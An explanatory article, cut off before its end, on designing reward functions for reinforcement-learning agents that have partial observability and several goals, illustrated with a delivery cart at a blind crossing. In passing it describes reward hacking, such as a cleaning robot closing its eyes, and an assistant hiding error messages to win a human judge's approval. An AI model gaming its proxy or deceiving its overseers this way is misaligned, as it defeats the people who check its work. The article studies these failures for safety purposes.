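# Designing safe reward functions for agents that see only part of their environment and pursue several goals

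## What the designer has to specify, and who cannot see what

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent improves its behaviour by acting and receiving a numerical score for each step. The reward function is the rule that produces the scores, and a cost is a negative reward. Researchers have applied the method to robots, wind farms, water reservoirs and road traffic. In each case, someone has to write the reward function or arrange for a machine to learn it. That person has a true objective in mind, even if no one has put it into words, but the agent receives a proxy reward that stands in for that objective. Designing a safe reward means choosing the proxy so that an agent that scores well also does no harm.

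Designing a safe reward function is difficult because most tasks have more than one goal (arrive soon, use little energy, avoid hitting anyone), and most machines have sensors that detect only part of their surroundings.

### A cart at a blind crossing

In an invented example, a delivery cart nears a crossing hidden by a wall, and with probability 0.1 a person is there. If the cart drives on, it loses no time but hits anyone who is there. Creeping across adds 10 seconds and is safe either way. The cart can also look before it decides, which adds 2 seconds. Its sensor misses a person 10% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nobody is there.

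The designer measures the score in seconds lost and still has to set the penalty for a collision, C seconds. The designer can't find C by measuring the cart or the crossing, because it represents how much delay they would accept to avoid hitting someone.

### The model with full sight

If the wall at the crossing were gone, the agent would see everything relevant to its task. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward. The process is "Markov" because the current state contains everything about the environment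 that matters for what happens next, so knowing the earlier history as well would not change the probabilities. The crossing has two relevant states, "person" and "no person". Driving on has a reward of −C if the person is there and 0 if not, and creeping has a reward of −10 in both cases.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. For tasks with no fixed end, the usual version shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

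return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount keeps the sum finite. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret it as the chance that the run continues after each step. If the run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, its expected total reward equals the discounted sum. The crossing is over in seconds, so γ can be 1 there.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected return. Expected return is an average, which matters for safety because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision with penalty C counts as a loss of only C/1000.

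Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved that a single running score can express what a designer wants exactly when the designer's preferences over possible histories satisfy five conditions. Four are the classical axioms of rational choice under risk, and the fifth governs how preferences carry over when the same experience comes before two different futures. One of the classical four, continuity, can fail at the crossing. It requires some probability of a collision at which the designer would be indifferent between running that risk and losing ten seconds. If the designer holds that no saving of time justifies any chance of a collision, there is no such probability, and no finite C can express that view.

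### When the agent has only observations

With the wall back in place, the cart can no longer observe directly which state it is in. The model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Karl Johan Åström described in 1965. It keeps the four parts of the MDP and adds a set of observations (the possible sensor reports) and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of receiving report o after action a has led to state s′. For the cart, the observation function is the sensor's table of error rates.

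To act on reports like these, an agent needs a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state given all that the agent has observed and done. Statisticians call the belief a sufficient statistic, which means that once the agent has it, the raw history adds nothing useful for choosing what to do next. An agent that reacts only to the latest report will do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, as Kaelbling and colleagues remark of a robot in an office building. Acting as if the most probable state were the truth also fails. Nobody is at the crossing nine times in ten, so the cart would always drive on, which would be disastrous when someone is there.

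Bayes' rule keeps the belief up to date. If b is the old belief, a the action and o the new report, the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O weights each state by how well it explains the report, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Looking does not move the person, so the prediction step changes nothing at the crossing and only the weighing remains. Suppose the sensor reads "clear". The probability that a person is there and the sensor misses them is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability that nobody is there and the sensor correctly reads "clear" is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The total probability of a "clear" reading is 0.865, so the reading lowers the probability of a person from 10% to about 1.2% (0.01 ÷ 0.865). An alarm raises it to two-thirds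 (0.09 ÷ 0.135), which leaves a one-in-three chance that the road is empty.

Because the belief sums up the history, planning in a POMDP amounts to planning in an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for an action is then the ordinary reward averaged over the belief, so driving on after a clear reading scores about −0.0116 × C. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks odd, as though the agent earned reward merely for believing that things are well. Their defence is that the belief comes from a correct model of the world and the sensor, so the average is the true expected reward. The defence is sound, but it depends on the model being correct. If the cart's model put the sensor's miss rate at 1% when the real rate was 10%, the same clear reading would bring the belief down to about 0.12%, and the cart would calculate a tenth of the true expected penalty for driving on, even though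 the reward function contained no errors.

A POMDP does not formally distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. The best-known small example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, is structured much like the crossing. An agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door earns a reward of 10, opening the other carries a penalty of 100, and listening carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. If the agent starts with no information about where the tiger is, the best long-run policy is to listen until it has heard two more growls from one side than the other, then open the door on the quieter side. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five. The agent's patience results from the penalties and the error rate together, since the reward function has no separate term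 for caution.

*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026), a paper on POMDP planning, describes the exact belief update as intractable when the set of states is large or continuous, so practical planners approximate it. Many learned controllers have no explicit belief and instead feed recent observations and actions into a neural network with a memory. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) found that adding such a memory improved simulated walking and running agents whose readings were noisy or dropped out. However, such a network usually produces no figure like "1.2%" that an engineer could check.

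### Several goals at once

So far, C has converted injuries into seconds. The designer can postpone that conversion. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward function that returns a vector, with one score for each goal, so the value of a policy is a list of expected returns. The cart has two goals, and five policies are enough to illustrate the comparison.

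| Policy | Expected seconds lost | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 0.10 |
| Look, then creep only after an alarm | 3.35 | 0.01 |
| Creep | 10 | 0 |
| Look, then drive on regardless | 2 | 0.10 |
| Look, then creep regardless | 12 | 0 |

(The 3.35 is the 2 seconds for looking plus 10 seconds in the 13.5% of cases that raise an alarm.)

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. Driving on dominates looking and then driving on regardless, because it is equally dangerous and 2 seconds faster. Creeping likewise dominates looking and then creeping regardless. The designer can discard the two dominated policies without a value for C. Dominance cannot rank the other three, because each beats the others on one goal and loses on the other. To choose among them, someone must supply a scalarisation, a rule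 that turns the vector into one number. One such rule is a weighted sum, seconds lost plus C times the probability of a collision, and which of the three policies comes out best depends on C.

In practice, designers tend to set rewards by trial and error. Hayes and colleagues describe engineers assigning rewards and penalties to events, training the agent, watching what it does, and adjusting the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. They object that the engineer never sees the policies that other numbers would have produced, and makes trade-offs that someone else should make, such as the government responsible for a reservoir.

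### Three kinds of missing sight

The POMDP limits only what the agent can observe of the state. In its usual form, it also assumes that the agent receives its rewards and that they are correct, and neither assumption is safe outside a simulation. It helps to ask separately what the agent can see, what the reward calculation can measure, and what the person judging the result can see, because fixing one of these limits can leave the others in place.

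**The agent cannot see the state.** The cart behind its wall is an example. Jeen and colleagues list the common causes as noisy sensors, objects that block the view, and a viewpoint fixed to the agent's own body. The reward function may be entirely correct, penalizing each collision by C, but the agent doesn't know which action will lead to one. It can partly make up for this by remembering, by looking, or with a better sensor.

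**The reward calculation cannot measure what matters.** *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early survey of how learning systems go wrong, published in 2016, gives the standard example of a cleaning robot that loses reward for each mess it sees. The robot can get a perfect score by closing its eyes. This is reward hacking, a high proxy reward with a poor result on the true objective, and it arises because the same camera guides the robot and measures its work. In principle, the belief calculation above always gives a reward that is computed from actions and observations and is equivalent to the true objective, but the paper warns that such a reward often involves long-term dependencies that make it prohibitively hard to use. The cart can have a similar problem. If its reward subtracts C only when the bumper registers a blow, there is no penalty when a pedestrian leaps aside and breaks a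 wrist, even if the cart has a perfect view round the corner.

A correct reward can also fail to reach the agent. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that see the full state but receive the reward only some of the time, for example because a supervisor has gone home or an instrument has broken. The task stays the same even when the agent doesn't receive the reward. Their method assumes the worst possible value for outcomes whose reward the agent can never observe. This is prudent but sometimes wasteful, because the agent avoids the good outcomes among them as firmly as the bad ones.

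Having several goals makes this worse, in a way researchers had largely overlooked. A conventional agent with one goal needs no rewards after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) showed that an agent with several goals can still need them when the scalarisation is not a weighted sum, because the right next action may then depend on how much each goal has already received. In the paper's example, the final score is the lower of two totals. The first step gives 4 to one goal or the other at random, and at the second step the agent chooses which goal gets another 4. An agent that saw the first reward gives the next one to the other goal and scores 4 every time, while one that did not see it has to guess and averages 2. If another route gives 3 to each goal for certain, only the agent that cannot see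 its rewards should take it. This matters in practice for robots, whose training rewards may come from motion-capture rigs or thermal cameras that stay in the laboratory.

**The person judging cannot see what the agent did.** Many systems now learn their reward from people, who compare two runs and say which they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that sees the full state while the human judge sees only part of it and forms a belief about the rest. One example is a software assistant that can hide the error messages from a failed installation. If the judge takes a clean screen as a good sign, training favours hiding the errors, because it maximises how good the judge believes a run to be. Better sensors for the agent would not help, because it already sees everything. At the crossing, suppose a supervisor grades trips from a log of arrival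 times and reported collisions. Nine times in ten, the cart that drove straight through has no reported collision and arrives 2 seconds ahead of the one that stopped to look, so the supervisor would grade it higher.

### The question

If the cart could see the whole crossing, the designer could set C to anything above 10 seconds, whether 11 or a million, and the cart would creep when a person was there and drive on when nobody was. With only one goal, there would be no C to choose. When the cart has both goals and a wall hides the person, the value of C helps decide whether the cart looks, creeps or drives on, even if the sensor model is accurate, the bumper registers every injury and the supervisor sees the whole trip. A reward that works with full sight and one goal can therefore stop working here.

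## Choosing which goals the reward mentions

The penalty C can protect pedestrians only because someone included collisions among the goals. The delivery cart's reward counts seconds and collisions. It leaves out splashing people at the bus stop, breaking parcels by shaking them and making noise at five in the morning, though the designer presumably cares about these too.

### Why goals go missing

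Designers forget some goals because they write a reward with particular situations in mind. Someone who has only watched the cart on dry days has little reason to think of puddles. Designers leave out other goals knowingly, because no instrument measures them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a service that ranks posts. Its designers can easily count advertising revenue. Measuring the quality of people's engagement or the diversity of the content takes effort and money, and measuring the well-being of the community is extremely hard. The designers therefore include revenue and engagement in the reward and knowingly leave out well-being.

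A method that helps designers catch goals they forgot may not help with goals they can't measure. Once a passer-by complains about the puddles, the designer can add a term for splashing, but they would have no data from which to calculate a term for community well-being.

### A weight of zero

In a weighted sum, leaving a goal out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so even the smallest gain on another goal outweighs any loss on the omitted one. If driving through the puddle saves the cart a tenth of a second, that route scores higher, however many people it splashes.

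Economists know this pattern from employment contracts. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers paid by results shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the argument over to AI. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. If the designer gives quality i a weight wᵢ and the evaluation gives it rᵢ, the agent behaves as if the weight were

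λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality the evaluation covers, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for one it does not.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real objective, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into a quality the evaluation doesn't cover, and that the designer always gets less than the ideal result. With λ at 0.8, an uncovered goal keeps a fifth of its weight. This may describe a language model that has absorbed some human values from its training text. A cart trained from scratch on a written reward has no other source of values, so its λ is effectively 1 and an uncovered goal keeps no weight.

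An agent can fall short of the ideal without doing harm, though. A slightly inconsiderate cart might still be better for the street than no cart. We need a model that specifies a starting point to tell when an omission leaves the designer worse off than before.

### Goals that share a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a state of the world as a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute the person cares about, with higher numbers better. The person's utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The attributes compete for resources, so a state is feasible only if G(s) ≤ 0, where G is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ.

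The robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only J of the L attributes. Starting from some initial state, it moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states, and its proxy score eventually approaches the highest feasible value (or grows without limit, if there is no highest value). The model doesn't specify which path the robot takes, so the results hold for any optimization method that produces such a path.

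By Theorem 1, if the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in its J attributes, and the path settles on a final state, then every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. The proof is by contradiction. If an unmentioned attribute were above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed budget to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

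This need not be a disaster, since the floor may be a tolerable place. Theorem 2 identifies when it is one. Its condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if omissions are costly in the following sense. Take any level u, however low, any continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and any attribute the proxy omits. Then there is some depth such that, if the omitted attribute's floor lies below it, optimizing the proxy drives utility down to u or lower. (If the proxy score never settles, utility may recover in between, but it keeps returning to that level.)

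The proof extends the earlier step. If the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, one of those states has the highest proxy score. Lowering the omitted attribute from there and spending the freed resources on a mentioned one produces a feasible state with a higher proxy score than any state in the set. The robot's proxy score approaches the highest feasible value, so it eventually exceeds every score in the set, and utility is then below u. Conversely, if the set is not compact, some attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays at or above u, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that a robot can maximize along such a path.

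### The ranking service in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give their ranking service four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. A floor of zero suits this example because an attribute's square rises with the attribute only when the attribute is not negative. Utility is highest, at 20, when all four attributes equal 5, which brings the sum of squares to the limit of 100.

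The proxy is revenue plus engagement. Its highest value comes from setting both to √50, or about 7.07, with nothing left for diversity or well-being. Suppose the service starts with a plain chronological ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being and earns little. One possible path is this:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
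| 1.6 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises at every step in the table, while true utility rises to its maximum and then falls below its starting value. The last step is the worst trade-off, since the proxy gains only 0.14 while diversity and well-being together lose their last 2 points. An engineer who watched only the proxy would see only that progress was slowing. True utility may peak lower on other paths, but every path ends at the same point.

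### When the theorem does not apply

A floor of zero limits the damage. If the proxy is a plain sum of J of the four attributes, utility ends at 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two and 17.3 for three. A service that named three of the four would finish slightly above its starting point of 17. Under Theorem 2, harm is guaranteed to be unlimited only where an omitted attribute can become extremely bad before it reaches its floor. Injuries to pedestrians can get much worse before reaching a floor than scratched paint on the cart can.

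The outcome also depends on how attributes trade off against each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it divided by the resources this uses up. One of their sufficient conditions for trouble is that sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. If utility and resource use were both simple sums, sensitivity would stay at 1, each point lost on one attribute would allow a gain of one point on another, and the final state would be as good as any. The theorem doesn't cover a goal that draws on no shared resource, an optimizer that stops early, or a proxy that changes during optimization.

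The model includes no sensors or beliefs, and the robot can steer the world into any feasible state. Partial observability enters the model only as one reason J is smaller than L.

### Writing a longer list

The figures for one, two and three attributes suggest naming more goals, which is good advice when the designer has merely forgotten one. A designer can look for gaps by finding two runs that score the same and asking why one of them is worse. But the list may grow faster than anyone can check it. Wang and Huang count at least one quality for each tool an agent can use and one more for each pair of tools that interact, so ten tools that all interact give at least 10 + 45 = 55 qualities. They prove that if resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities evaluated tends towards zero. Their proof does not weight qualities by importance,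 so the share of harm that goes unchecked could be much smaller or larger than the share of qualities that goes unchecked.

A goal that can't be measured poses a different problem. Designers commonly reward something measurable that leads to it instead. If the cart's designer can't measure whether pedestrians feel safe, they might reward the cart for looking before it crosses. But looking is only a means to that goal, and if each look added a second to the cart's score instead of subtracting two, the cart would score highest by standing at the crossing and looking forever.

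*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how small such a mistake can be. Its example has three states: a common state, a means and an end. The common state has reward 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. The agent then reaches the means, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the end, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The best policy keeps moving and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, or 0.97 when M is 100 and ε is 0.01. If a proxy reward gives the means +1 instead of −1, still only a hundredth of the reward for the end, staying at the means earns 1 per step under the proxy, while repeating the cycle earns an average of 0.99. The agent therefore stays at the means, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest that any policy can get.

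Their main theorem covers proxies that mix each state's true reward with its value, the reward expected from that state onwards. The best policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward if M is large enough and ε small enough, however small the share of value in the mixture. The proof covers only this three-state world, which the agent sees in full. They expect the same failure wherever the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat but earns less reward than average. In an earlier experiment they cite, with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. They also prove that a common method of learning rewards from human comparisons can produce such a mixture by itself when people judge a step by where it leads.

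A year later the same three researchers asked how much a safe reward would have to contain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assume that the reward depends only on outcomes, that the designer fixes it in advance, and that the agent then learns its environment and maximizes the reward. They compare two ignorant machines. One acts with no information about the world or the designer, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, and it does little damage. The other understands the world thoroughly and maximizes a goal unrelated to the designer's, with far worse results. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between the two. To stay at or above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

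bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ v)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. v is the second machine's expected reward plus half its standard deviation. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two probabilities are and grows as v approaches zero. The factor 1/p appears because most safe outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many fallbacks. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the authors imagine terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes.

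The formula is less alarming at moderate values. With V† at 0.5, v at 0.01 and p at one in a million, it gives about 2.3 million bits, the size of a small photograph. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if p is far smaller or v is extremely close to zero, and the paper estimates neither from a real system. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about the rewards of similar ones. A second version lets groups of similar outcomes share a reward and gives a bound of the same form, but it still assumes that the groups are independent of one another.

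A third theorem shows that with any amount of information about the designer's wishes, however small, some proxy optimized to some degree will beat the first uninformed machine, provided that some equally uninformed policies are better than others. The ranking service behaves the same way, since optimizing its two-goal proxy increases utility until it reaches 20. The theorem does not give a method for finding the point at which to stop optimizing.

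A result can be harmful without being catastrophic. A follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), takes as its baseline the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent. Results below that baseline are harmful, but some, such as a robot knocking over a vase, are hardly catastrophic. The paper measures the degree of catastrophe by how far the result has fallen from the baseline towards the value of a world whose course is unrelated to human preferences. By this standard, the ranking service's fall from 17 to 14.1 is harmful, but the four numbers alone are not enough to determine whether it is catastrophic. The definitions also extend to POMDPs.

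### Penalizing side effects

If nobody can list every attribute that matters, perhaps the agent can leave the unlisted ones unchanged. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if every unmentioned attribute stays at its starting value and the proxy is the true utility with those values filled in, each gain on the proxy is by construction an equal gain in utility. However, holding attributes fixed can sacrifice a lot of utility. The ranking service starts with its whole budget in use, so the robot can't improve anything while diversity and well-being are fixed at 6.9, and utility stays at 17 when 20 is possible.

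The practical difficulty is to freeze things that nobody has listed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

The function d measures how far the agent has changed the world from some baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that change. A robot crossing a room should walk round a vase, because the detour reduces its reward by less than the penalty for breaking the vase would. It should still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

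Each obvious choice of baseline creates a different bad incentive. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent is penalized even for irreversible changes that others make. In a sushi restaurant, it would score better by taking a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, and follow both branches forward to catch delayed effects.

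If d, the measure of change, only records whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages, over all possible states, how much harder each has become to reach. A room whose only features are two vases, each intact or broken, has four possible states, all reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves two states reachable, for a penalty of 2/4, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 3/4. The second vase therefore adds half as much to the penalty as the first. A related measure, attainable utility, replaces reachable states with the scores the agent could still achieve on a set of other reward functions.

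Krakovna and colleagues found that both measures avoided all the bad incentives in small grid worlds when combined with the step-by-step baseline. The researchers consider this a bare minimum and do not claim a complete solution.

Their method assumes that the agent sees the full state, which severely limits its use here. To compute the penalty, the cart has to know what it changed and what would have happened otherwise. It could average the penalty over its belief, but if its world model has no vases, the penalty for breaking one will be zero. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for a cart halfway across a road. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) concludes that existing impact measures are limited to relatively simple environments because they require observing the state.

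The computation needed to calculate reachability naively grows with the square of the number of states, but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that attainable utility with a single learned auxiliary reward discouraged side effects in more complex environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight β with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, with guarantees on the rate of violations.

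*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) also tests a penalty, on agents built on language models that grant one another favours that can damage an absent team's work. Penalising such damage cut the harmful share of risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less. Because the researchers named the harm in the penalty, the result is better evidence for listing a known goal than for protecting goals nobody has thought of.

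### Changing the list as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep the list short and revise it. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue before anyone could react. The only safe move is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces an unmentioned attribute only as far as doing so increases a mentioned one.

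Under that assumption, naming the J attributes with the highest sensitivity guarantees an improvement, as long as the state stays near where it was when the person chose them. At the start of the ranking example, the sensitivity of revenue and engagement is about 0.31 and that of diversity and well-being is about 0.07, so the two-goal proxy is the right choice at first. The mistake is to keep using it as the state changes. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the robot. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to update the proxy in time.

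Revising the proxy and freezing attributes together give a stronger result. If each new proxy names the most and the least sensitive attributes and the robot holds all the others constant, the process converges to the best feasible state.

All of this requires a person who sees the whole state. Someone has to notice that well-being has sunk to 5, yet the designers omitted well-being because they could not measure it. Regular revision is a sound remedy for forgotten goals, since people complain about puddles. But when a goal was left out because no instrument measures it, the person revising the list cannot measure it either. Marklund and colleagues also suggest continual updating as a way around their information bound, but they leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe.

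### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot can also be more cautious about the list of goals it has been given. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer chose that reward because it produced good behaviour in the environments they had in mind, so it may be weak evidence in other environments.

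Their rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass. The inference starts from a model of the designer, who is more likely to write a proxy the better it works in training:

P(proxy | true weights) ∝ exp(q × true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

The number q represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate set of true weights. The researchers approximate the normalizing term in this calculation, because computing it exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written.

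Suppose the training environment has no lava and the designer's reward does not mention it. The true weight on lava could be −10, 0 or +10. All three lead to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward gives no evidence about which is correct, and if they were equally likely beforehand they remain so. A robot that took the reward literally would use a weight of 0 and cross lava to save a few steps. A robot that averaged over the three weights would do the same, since their mean is 0. To avoid the lava, the robot has to plan for the worst plausible weight, which is −10.

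Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector. It saw each square only as 50 numbers, whose typical values depended on the terrain. Robots that inferred the true reward and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. The advantage was clearest when the designer's reward used the raw numbers. When a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. For the other robots, the behaviour used to infer the reward now depended on the classifier's labels. Those labels are not a linear function of the raw numbers, so a weighted sum of the numbers was harder to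 fit to that behaviour.

The method can make a robot wary only of things that look unfamiliar to its sensors, so it would not help if lava and dirt produced identical readings. The researchers admit that the caution is also indiscriminate, since the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold too. The set of candidate rewards must include something close to the true one, which is hard to ensure when the rewards are simple weighted sums.

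Later work also plans against many candidates. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of proxies that remain sufficiently correlated with the true reward. How much protection this gives depends on where the correlation holds. For the ranking service, the proxy and the true utility rise together until utility reaches 20, then move in opposite directions.

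### One environment at a time

The same inference can make a designer's work easier. Normally an engineer looks for one reward that works in every test environment, and a change that fixes the agent's behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets people write a separate reward for each environment. The program treats each of these as evidence about a single true reward, multiplies the probabilities, and plans with the average reward under the resulting distribution.

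User studies compared writing a separate reward for each environment with writing one reward for all of them. The studies involved 30 people working on grid worlds and 60 working on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. In new environments, the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable true reward. Across a wider range of grid worlds, the advantage shrank to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When all five were present, designing a reward for each environment meant solving the full problem again, and the two methods performed about equally. The time saving was clear with five environments,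 but not with three, seven or nine.

The participants, recruited online, saw the path the robot should take and adjusted a labelled slider for each feature until the robot followed that path. They did not have to decide which features mattered. The study therefore supports using separate rewards to set the weights on a list of goals that is already complete.

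## Combining several goals into one score

Even with a complete list of goals and a score for each, an agent needs a rule that turns the scores into a ranking of policies. Most designers use a weighted sum, but some trade-offs can't be obtained with any choice of weights, and the rules that can produce them make learning harder for agents.

### Four rules and three policies

Suppose the delivery cart can follow one of three policies, each scored from 0 to 10 on speed and on safety. The fast policy earns (10, 0), the balanced one (4, 4) and the cautious one (0, 10). For now, assume each policy earns the same scores on every run. None of the three dominates another.

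A fast policy might score 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a cautious policy 0 and 10, and a balanced policy 4 for each. A weighted sum gives speed a weight w between 0 and 1, and safety the weight 1 − w. The fast policy's total is then 10w, the cautious policy's is 10(1 − w), and the balanced policy's is 4 for any w. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so the fast or the cautious policy always totals at least 5, and the balanced policy never has the highest total.

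Other rules select it easily. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines several, including the last three in this table.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | By w × speed + (1 − w) × safety | Fast or cautious |
| Strict priority, safety first | By safety, with speed only breaking ties | Cautious |
| Threshold, safety at least 3 | By speed once safety reaches 3, and by safety below that | Balanced |
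| Worst goal | By the lower of the two scores | Balanced |

These rules also have drawbacks. Under strict priority, the cart gives up any amount of speed for the smallest gain in safety, and since real policies rarely tie on safety, speed hardly ever affects the choice. A threshold (the usual form of a limit on cost) gives no credit for safety beyond 3. The worst-goal rule needs comparable scales, because if safety alone were scored from 0 to 100, speed would nearly always be the lower score.

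On a graph with speed on one axis and safety on the other, the balanced policy lies inside the straight line that joins the two extremes. A weighted sum can only pick policies on the outer edge, so it never picks the balanced one. Balanced policies can fall inside the line when pursuing one goal interferes with pursuing the other. *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) gives a small model in which effort on one goal reduces the return on effort on the other. In the strongest version, full effort on one goal and none on the other earns (1, 0), while half effort on each earns only (0.25, 0.25). A plain average of the two scores is 0.5 for the extreme policy and 0.25 for the balanced one, so it favours the extreme.

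At the blind crossing, looking first is the best policy for some values of C, the collision penalty. If looking took 8 seconds instead of 2, the cart would lose 9.35 seconds on average by looking and then creeping only after an alarm. This policy would score better than driving on only if C exceeded about 104, and better than creeping only if C were below 65. No value of C meets both conditions, so none would make looking first the best policy, even though neither of the other two policies would dominate it.

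### The average outcome and the single run

A designer might see no need for the balanced policy because a random mix of the other two scores higher on average, but every run of that mix fails completely on one goal. If the cart tosses a coin before each run and follows the fast policy on heads and the cautious one on tails, its average score is (5, 5), compared with (4, 4) for the balanced policy. Half the runs score zero on safety, and the other half score zero on speed.

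Whether the coin toss is an improvement depends on when the designer applies the scalarisation. Write u for the rule and G for the list of total scores in a run. There are two possibilities:

utility of the average outcome = u(average of G)

average utility per run = average of u(G)

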